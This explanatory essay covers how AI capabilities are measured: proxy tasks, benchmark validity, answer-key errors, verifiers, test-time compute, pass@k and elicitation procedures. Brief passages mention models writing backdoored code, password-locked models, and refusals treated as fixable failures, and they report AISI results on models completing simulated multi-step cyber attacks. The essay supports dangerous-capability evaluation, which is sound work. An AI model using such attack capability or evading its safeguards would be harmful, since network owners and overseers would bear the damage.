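Testers might use finding a memory error in a program as a proxy for breaking into a network. A model that can't find memory errors might still get in by trying leaked passwords or persuading an employee to reveal one. Even if the testers ran the proxy task flawlessly, they could wrongly conclude that the model can't break in, because they hadn't thought of the other routes.

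Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps defend the assumption for human misuse, if evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could defend it for a model acting on its own, which might take a route no human would think of.

Their condition is strict, and a proxy that falls short of it can still provide evidence. Say a tester starts with a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and believes that 90% of models with the ability would pass the proxy, along with 30% of models without it. A failure then lowers the chance to

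$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 3.4\%.$$

If other routes exist and half of the capable models would pass, the same failure lowers it only to about 15%. The tester has to estimate that share and can't account for routes nobody has thought of.

An easier proxy task is more likely to be necessary for the dangerous capability. For instance, almost any attack on a network involves reading error messages. But current models can all do that, so this proxy would never rule out that a model can attack a network. Passing it wouldn't show that a model is dangerous either.

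Developers also use proxies to get early warning about future models. They test for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart give the plausible example that a model will learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But the gap between the two abilities must also be long enough for developers to run a test in between, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting that gap.

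### Construct validity

Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. A set of school maths questions may be labelled "reasoning", and people then quote the score as a measure of reasoning. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

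In a review of benchmark papers, about 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Error bounds for a finite test assume that its questions were drawn at random from a defined set, but only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions this way, and 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

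An exam reused to test a model can carry assumptions that don't suit the model. AIME, an American school maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths word problems. Solving these problems takes reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly gets a low score. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but less clearly valid as evidence of logical reasoning.

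*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check that requires several benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the correlations should also distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The check can reveal a benchmark that doesn't belong with the others, but it won't reveal an assumption they all share, such as that every problem has a short answer.

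### Errors in the answer key

Four-fifths of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. The stored answers can be wrong, even on carefully made tests. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At its launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024) estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

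As models improve, wrong answers in the key account for a larger share of the errors a test records. Suppose 5% of the stored answers are wrong and a model never matches a wrong one. If the model solves 60% of the problems, the scoring program marks it wrong on 43%, and only 3 of those 43 percentage points come from errors in the key. If it solves 99%, the program marks it wrong on about 6%, and about five-sixths of that comes from errors in the key.

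Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this with *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. The team converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that scoring could be automatic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run code, got 49 of the 50 right.

The organisers had at first marked the model wrong on several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after the corrections the model's answers were right. The one remaining failure was on a problem that gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. No model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution plays on the terms of the prompt. After the final runs,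 they also found that two other prompts had left a convention unspecified, and they changed the key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but not lower it, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key isn't rechecked. With numbers this hard to guess, such a match would probably require the model and an expert to make the same mistake.

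### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. At 49 out of 50, GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated TheoPhysEval. A much better model could gain at most one point, on a problem that may be unfair, and a one-point difference could easily be due to chance when each model has run only once. If the 50 problems had been drawn at random from a larger pool, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra would run from about 90% to 99.6%, but they were not, because the organisers invited experts they knew. The benchmark still works for weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 problems under the same conditions.

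A near-perfect score also doesn't mean that the model has mastered theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues call the test's questions "turn-the-crank" problems, which use known techniques to extend a known result. They advised contributors to publish important results instead of donating them to the test. Test authors who need a stored answer to every question can't include one that nobody has solved.

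### Scoring with a verifier

A test doesn't need an answer key if its answers can be checked without knowing them in advance. Most people would take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. A procedure that checks answers this way is called a verifier.

In July 2026 a much harder problem turned out to have an answer that is almost as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others by polynomial formulas. At any point, the rates at which each output changes with each input form a square matrix, whose determinant is called the Jacobian. If the Jacobian isn't zero at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places, so the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere,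 a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. With $u = 1 + xy$ as shorthand, the map sends $(x, y, z)$ to

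$$\big(u^3z + y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big).$$

The checker first has to confirm that the formulas are polynomials, which is clear at a glance because they contain only sums and products.

Next comes the Jacobian. Very close to the origin the map is approximately $(z, y, 2x)$, and the determinant there is

$$\begin{vmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{vmatrix} = -2.$$

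The determinant has to be −2 everywhere, so the checker works out all nine rates of change as polynomials, multiplies out the determinant and confirms that every term except −2 cancels. A computer algebra program can do this easily, though it is tedious by hand.

Finally, the checker needs two different points that the map sends to the same place. Tao lists three, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, which all go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, for example, $u$ is $-\tfrac12$ and the three outputs are

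$$-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0.$$

No inverse can send $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ back to three points, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

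Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Tao notes that the determinant of a map like this could have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the three formulas together have only 360 to adjust, and a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

Even a spot check of the determinant would be strong evidence that it is −2 everywhere, unlike a spot check of a program that adds correctly except on one hidden run of inputs. If the determinant differed from −2 anywhere, the difference would be a polynomial of degree at most 18, and its non-zero values couldn't all lie in a small region. When the checker draws each input at random from a million whole numbers, such a polynomial is zero at most 18 times in a million, so a single random point would almost certainly reveal the error.

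The check doesn't show why the map works. Tao traces the three colliding points to the fact that a cubic with three different linear factors splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, but he still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for another part of the construction. A grader can score an answer without such explanations, a reference solution, or a view on how to find one. But someone still had to pose the question, and mathematicians had done so long before.

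### A score without a ceiling

A verifier that only returns "right" or "wrong" still has a top score. Some problems, such as the search for elliptic curves of high rank, let a solver keep improving its result.

An elliptic curve is a certain kind of cubic equation in two unknowns, and mathematicians look for its rational solutions, which are whole numbers or fractions. The curve $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ contains the point (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again where $x = 129/100$, which gives another rational solution. Drawing more lines through the points found so far gives infinitely many. Every rational solution on this curve comes from (3, 5) in this way, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 has 32 independent starting points, none of which can be built from the others.

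The record rank for an elliptic curve rose from at least 29 to at least 32 during 2026. In September, Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported that Claude had beaten the earlier record in days, after mathematicians had searched for years. *Curve #302*, an August entry on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, has rank at least 31 and is listed with its 31 points. The record page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 points of a curve found by Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li.

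To check such an entry, a program tests whether each point satisfies the equation and whether the points are independent. It can test independence by computing the regulator, a determinant that is zero exactly when the points are dependent. For the rank-31 curve, the regulator is about $5.5 \times 10^{39}$, safely above zero.

The points prove only a lower bound on the curve's rank, because the curve might have another independent point that nobody has found. When theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, posted the new record in October, the claim that the rank is *exactly* 32 depended on two unproved conjectures. Similarly, examples can show that a model has certain abilities, but ruling out others takes theory.

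A record of this kind has drawbacks as a measure of AI. Its steps are not equal units of ability, since going from 31 to 32 may be much harder or easier than going from 30 to 31. The record also depends on human expertise, the search method and the available computing power, as well as the model. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, so the measure may still have a ceiling, though not one chosen by a test's author.

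### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

Several groups now build benchmarks entirely from questions that nobody has answered. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered about three million unanswered Stack Exchange questions down to 500, on subjects from number theory to science fiction. Most of these questions have no exact way to check an answer, so language models screen the answers for factual and logical errors and judge each one repeatedly. Nie and colleagues call these screens "validators" because they are meant to rule out wrong answers and can't prove that an answer is right. At launch, the best model's answers passed the screen on 15% of the questions. Human reviewers then confirmed that some of those answers were correct, so the 15% measures how many answers passed the screen, not how many were right.

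Epoch AI took a stricter approach with FrontierMath: Open Problems, which includes only problems whose solutions a custom program can check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their positions. To check a solution, the program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026, and Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI in August, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

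Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains why the benchmark has no percentage scores. Epoch retires each problem once someone solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery. It also guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. In some cases the required object may not exist, and the verifier can confirm an object but not its absence. So a model that solves none of the remaining problems may have failed partly because some of them are impossible.

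Other checkers can handle proofs as well as objects, including proofs that something doesn't exist. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solutions must be written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

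A failure on this benchmark may also mean that a model found the idea but couldn't write it out in Lean within the budget. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

### What a verifier leaves unchecked

A verifier certifies only the property it checks, even if the model doesn't try to exploit the scoring code. A Lean certificate, for example, establishes the formal statement as written, which may not be the problem mathematicians had in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

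Some of Epoch's verifiers check for strong numerical evidence instead of proof. A program that factors enormous numbers within a time limit very probably uses a new method, but its success doesn't prove that the method works in general. Verifiers can also reject correct solutions, and Epoch dropped two problems in July 2026 after deciding that their verifiers would do this too often.

A verifier also doesn't establish who did the reasoning. A team of people using AI solved another of Epoch's problems, about a symmetry group called M23, and one of them said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first recorded the solution as human, then introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases in September. The label doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, but it matters a great deal if the result is used as evidence of what a model can do alone.

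Many tasks have no verifier. *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark of physics research, points out that in theoretical physics a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. People can read the arguments instead, as they do for First Proof, a set of research-level maths problems. The best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on these problems in June 2026, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Reading the arguments is slow, and it carries a risk of human error, as the physicists' answer key did.

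For other abilities, no program can check the result, such as whether a plan for an attack would work in the real world or whether a research question is worth asking. Chandra and colleagues think the models they tested are still poor at choosing questions and tend to propose problems that dwell on details a physicist would find dull. This is their impression from experience, which they couldn't quantify.

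## Drawing out more by search at test time

If a program can check answers, a tester doesn't have to judge a model by its first attempt. The model can try a problem hundreds of times, or work on it for hours, and the program will pick out any answer that passes. The tester can also look for a better prompt, give the model tools, or write software that organises its work. All these methods use extra computing power while the model is running (at "test time") and don't change its weights, as training on the task would. They search for better answers to a task that someone has already chosen, so finding new tasks takes other methods.

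### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompt search automatically rewrites a model's instructions. An optimiser proposes variants of a prompt, runs the model with each one on practice problems, and builds further variants from those that score best. The tester then runs the model with the highest-scoring prompt on problems not used in the search.

Luck alone can look like a large gain on the practice problems. Suppose the model would solve 70% of a large pool of problems with any of 30 prompts. On 200 practice problems, chance typically moves each prompt's score by about three points. If those chance errors are independent, the best of the 30 prompts will score about 77% on average, an apparent gain of seven points that is due entirely to chance.

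Public leaderboards usually give every model the same fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) combined HELM, a collection of benchmarks, with DSPy, a tool for building and optimising prompts, and found that the choice of prompt could materially change a leaderboard. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimising prompts changed how models ranked. It tested only two optimisation methods, did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the results varied, and left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Newer models may be less sensitive to the prompt, but the study can't show whether they are.

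A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and then a command, such as an instruction to run a program. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the output to the text the model reads, and prompts the model for the next step. The model can then fix a program that crashed. On long tasks this text becomes too long for the model to read at once, so many scaffolds replace the older parts with a summary that the model writes.

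Other scaffolds search more systematically. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe one called Tree of Thoughts. In one test puzzle, the model must make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes several first steps, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. It rates how promising each set of remaining numbers looks, and the scaffold continues from the sets rated highest. From 6, 9 and 13, the model can reach 13 − 9 = 4 and then 6 × 4 = 24. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this search takes more than 100 times as much computing as writing a single solution.

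### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of ten points on a maths test can't be compared directly with a gain of ten points on a trivia test, so Davidson and colleagues converted gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score using some method, and a model without the method would need training compute $C'$ to reach the same score, the method's compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

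Google, for example, trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text. The larger model therefore took about nine times as much compute to train. On two sets of maths word problems, prompting the smaller model to reason step by step improved its score by more than this ninefold increase in training compute did.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the methods they surveyed were worth a factor of more than 5, and some more than 20. Some of these methods involve a little extra training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Putting solved examples in the prompt was worth a factor of more than 26 on one set of language tests but only about 2 on two others. On a coding benchmark, GPT-3.5 in an elaborate agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, a gain they estimated at a factor of more than 10. The scaffold used about 80 times as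 much computing per problem.

These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took them from other papers' results and have little confidence in any single one. A method that improves one benchmark score as much as 20 times the training would isn't necessarily as useful overall, because extra training tends to help with many tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps with few. The measure also fails when a scaffold lets a model do something it otherwise couldn't do at all, such as play Minecraft.

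More recent models allow a comparison between computing spent on training and computing spent on answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the best models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models in one band of training compute needed about 111,300 tokens, while models with roughly a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The paper gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. The paper also compares different models from different dates, so better training methods may account for some of the difference.

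### Repeated sampling and pass@k

The usual measure for repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a problem, a tester runs the model $n$ times, counts the $c$ correct answers and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. If a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, pass@1 is 2%. For pass@50, all 50 picks are failures only if both successes are among the 50 attempts left out, so

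$$\text{pass@}50 = 1 - \frac{50}{100}\times\frac{49}{99} \approx 75\%.$$

Treating 2% as the true success rate gives a simpler estimate of $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the formula above, shows that this simpler estimate is too low on average. The formula is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. It would have given 50% with one success in the 100 attempts instead of two, and zero with none. With two successes in 100 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.24% to 7%, which puts pass@50 anywhere between 11% and 97%.

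*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that $n$ should be reasonably large relative to $k$, and 100 attempts are too few for a stable pass@50. The attempts must also be independent and at the same problem. Some people have applied the formula to a single program run on 100 test cases, which doesn't measure how a second program would perform.

Two models with the same pass@1 can improve by very different amounts with repeated sampling, and a tester who runs each model only once per problem would not see the difference. Suppose both score 2% on a test of 100 problems. One always solves the same two problems and never any others, so its pass@50 is still 2%. The other has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt, so its pass@50 is about 64%.

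A high pass@k can also mean nothing at all. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

A model that remembered its earlier guesses would need at most four. Picking out the correct guess here requires the answer key. Someone without the key who chose one of the ten guesses at random would be back to a 25% chance of being right.

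Repeated sampling is therefore useful only with some way to select an answer. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it can help a model that is right 40% of the time and makes scattered errors, but it's of little use to one that is right twice in 100 attempts. Another option is to have a second model rate the answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study quoted in METR's (2026) review of capability metrics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. But where no program could check the answers, voting and rating models gained little from samples beyond the first several hundred.

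Pass@50 measures how often at least one of 50 attempts is correct, but users need a reliable verifier to pick out the correct attempt and achieve that success rate. Some tasks, including some harmful ones, come with their own verifier. For example, a person trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

### Larger token budgets

A tester can also let each attempt run for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in June 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same ReAct-style scaffold, which let them submit up to 999 answers in a run. Each model made ten runs on each task. In five of them it learned whether each answer was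 right, and in the other five it got only an acknowledgement.

McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that published tests typically allow to a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some models |
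| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-knowledge questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some models |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software tasks | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and 12 maths problems is a very small sample. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model allowed repeated submissions could find the right answers by guessing.

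AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post on this work, gives larger figures. It reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That starting budget is well below the top of the typical range in the table. For Humanity's Last Exam, the post reports a gain of about 22% with a limit of 5 million tokens. This is presumably a proportional increase. It can't be in percentage points if it describes the same runs as the paper, which found a gain of only 11.9 points from a much lower starting budget.

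The scoring rule also affects these results. A run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. The measured score therefore can't fall as the budget grows, and it is achievable in practice only if someone can pick out the right submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

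Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Users can often get this kind of feedback on code by running it, but not easily on a question about ancient history.

### The plateau on HealthBench

All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. Almost every run ended long before the 10-million-token limit, because the scaffold stopped a run once a model gave at least three equivalent answers in a row.

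McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may depend mostly on what a model already knows, the grader may fail to reward better answers, or the scaffold may not suit the task. According to AISI's post, extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Starting afresh seemed to help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs with the same total budget, counting a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above 0.38. The success rate rose from 50% with one run to 78% with ten.

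Some of that rise may come from grading errors. A small language model graded HealthBench, and McFadyen and colleagues compared a sample of its scores with those of two stronger models. Where the stronger models agreed, the small one graded 17% of answers more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not when only the best of ten attempts counts. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten grades was more than 0.20 too high. The errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so the real effect is probably smaller, but ten attempts still give more chances of a lucky grade, as ten guesses do on a multiple-choice question.

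Ten runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. Grading errors can't explain the gain, because the small model used for grading had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in the sample.

Splitting the budget barely helped on FrontierMath. The three newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one, since a short run may end before the model has made much progress.

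### Newer models and longer tasks

AISI says that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra computing, and McFadyen and colleagues' results support this on some benchmarks. Once models had begun to solve tasks, each tenfold increase in tokens helped newer ones more on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, while their savings in tokens were less consistent.

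An earlier study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), found that extra computation helped less as problems became more complex, and that using more tokens didn't necessarily improve accuracy. It tested older models such as GPT-4o and o1, which may explain part of the difference.

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's *time horizon* on cybersecurity tasks, which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate drops below 80%. For the most capable models in its July 2026 analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in time horizons over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

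The largest budgets in these studies went to simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and scores did not plateau. On the larger of the two simulations, which has 32 steps, the average number completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the other simulation, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

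McFadyen and colleagues later examined the 32-step simulation with a partly different set of five models and did find plateaus for two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, at a high one, where it had less left to gain.

### One budget or a whole curve

Testing every model with the same modest budget makes it possible to compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for this reason, while acknowledging that the limit understates what models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, models have little room left to improve on the test. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

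Cost may also keep a benchmark's author from setting a generous budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 for every model.

The number of tokens needed also grows quickly, because AISI's success rates rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. If each doubling adds three points, going from 40% to 70% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that a logarithmic horizontal axis can make this growth hard to see, because steady progress looks like a straight line even though each further point takes exponentially more compute. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%.

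But low budgets can make models look much weaker than they are. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Each task would probably take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars' worth of work, while each AI run costs at most a few dollars. Many published results also don't state the budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 sources they reviewed gave no token limit.

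They recommend reporting the score as a curve over a range of budgets. Noam Brown made the same proposal in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, arguing that single numbers obscure trends that matter for safety. A curve still allows comparisons between models, since anyone can read off each model's score at 2.5 million tokens. Someone still has to pay for the largest budget on the curve.

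Testers often save money by running a model once with a large budget and noting when it succeeded. METR's review of metrics explains that the early part of a long run may understate what the model would have done if it had known its budget was small. Someone with a week to finish a job will start differently from someone with a day, and the same may be true of a model.

Different decisions depend on different parts of the curve. A company choosing a coding assistant mostly needs to know what the model can do for a few dollars, while a government worried about a well-funded attacker needs to know what it can do with a large budget. The AI security company Irregular has proposed another useful measure, the average cost per success. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. This figure is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the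 budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

Models can become more economical even as the bill for running them rises. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same work from spending more because the job is larger. A model that spends $5 on a job worth $20 of human labour costs a quarter as much as the person. If a later model spends $50 on a job worth $1,000, it spends ten times as much but costs a twentieth as much as the person.

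### Procedures for elicitation

A larger budget won't help a model if a bug in the scaffold cuts off half of its instructions. In 2024, METR published a procedure for finding such problems and deciding what to do about them. It requires a set of practice tasks as well as the real test. The tester first gives the model the best available tools and scaffold and at least basic fine-tuning, then reads its failures on the practice tasks.

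METR sorts failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. Examples are the cut-off instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

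The tester repairs every spurious failure, including those that first appear in the real test, and may even count a run with such a failure as a success. The tester tries to fix real failures on the practice tasks but accepts any that appear in the real test. With tradeoffs, the tester may either repair them during the real test or fix the main ones on the practice tasks and accept the rest.

The testers then run several checks. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks may mean that they have tuned the scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. Occasional success on very hard tasks may come from lucky guesses. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are known, or on a password-locked model. Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have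 added is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to disprove these claims.

METR described this as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. The procedure also tends to overestimate the model. Counting a refusal as a success makes sense for a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could become, but it would be misleading in a certificate that the model can do a job.

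A year later, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* instead set standards for experiments that compare ways of eliciting an ability. Researchers choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the practice data, and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. They also fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI wants to relate the results to the skills and resources of different attackers, since an amateur may be unable to build the scaffold an expert would use. To justify the effort, it cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are equivalent to multiplying training compute by five to twenty, a range close to Davidson and colleagues' estimates.

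### What a plateau shows about an upper limit

According to METR's review, testers often raise the budget until the score stops improving and treat the result as the model's limit, and METR has done this in its own work on time horizons. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it can't be an upper limit. A score that has leveled off is better evidence of a limit, but only for the prompt, tools, scaffold and stopping rule used in that test.

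A few runs can also decide whether a curve counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it rises at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. Two more successes in that doubling would be enough to make the curve count as rising on a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, and one would be enough on the 12 FrontierMath problems.

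A curve can also be flat because the next success takes many more tokens than the tester has used so far. AISI found that no model completed the whole 32-step simulation with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million and counted only complete runs would have seen a flat line at zero. Counting the steps completed, as AISI also did, would have shown progress much sooner.

According to joelbkr, the best score on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, kept improving as the number of attempts grew. METR's staff had expected a plateau because the models of the time seemed far too weak for the benchmark. Single attempts did typically level off, but the model can see its score as it works, so a simple scaffold could start a new attempt whenever progress stalled and keep the best result. Testing only single attempts would have underestimated what the models could do.

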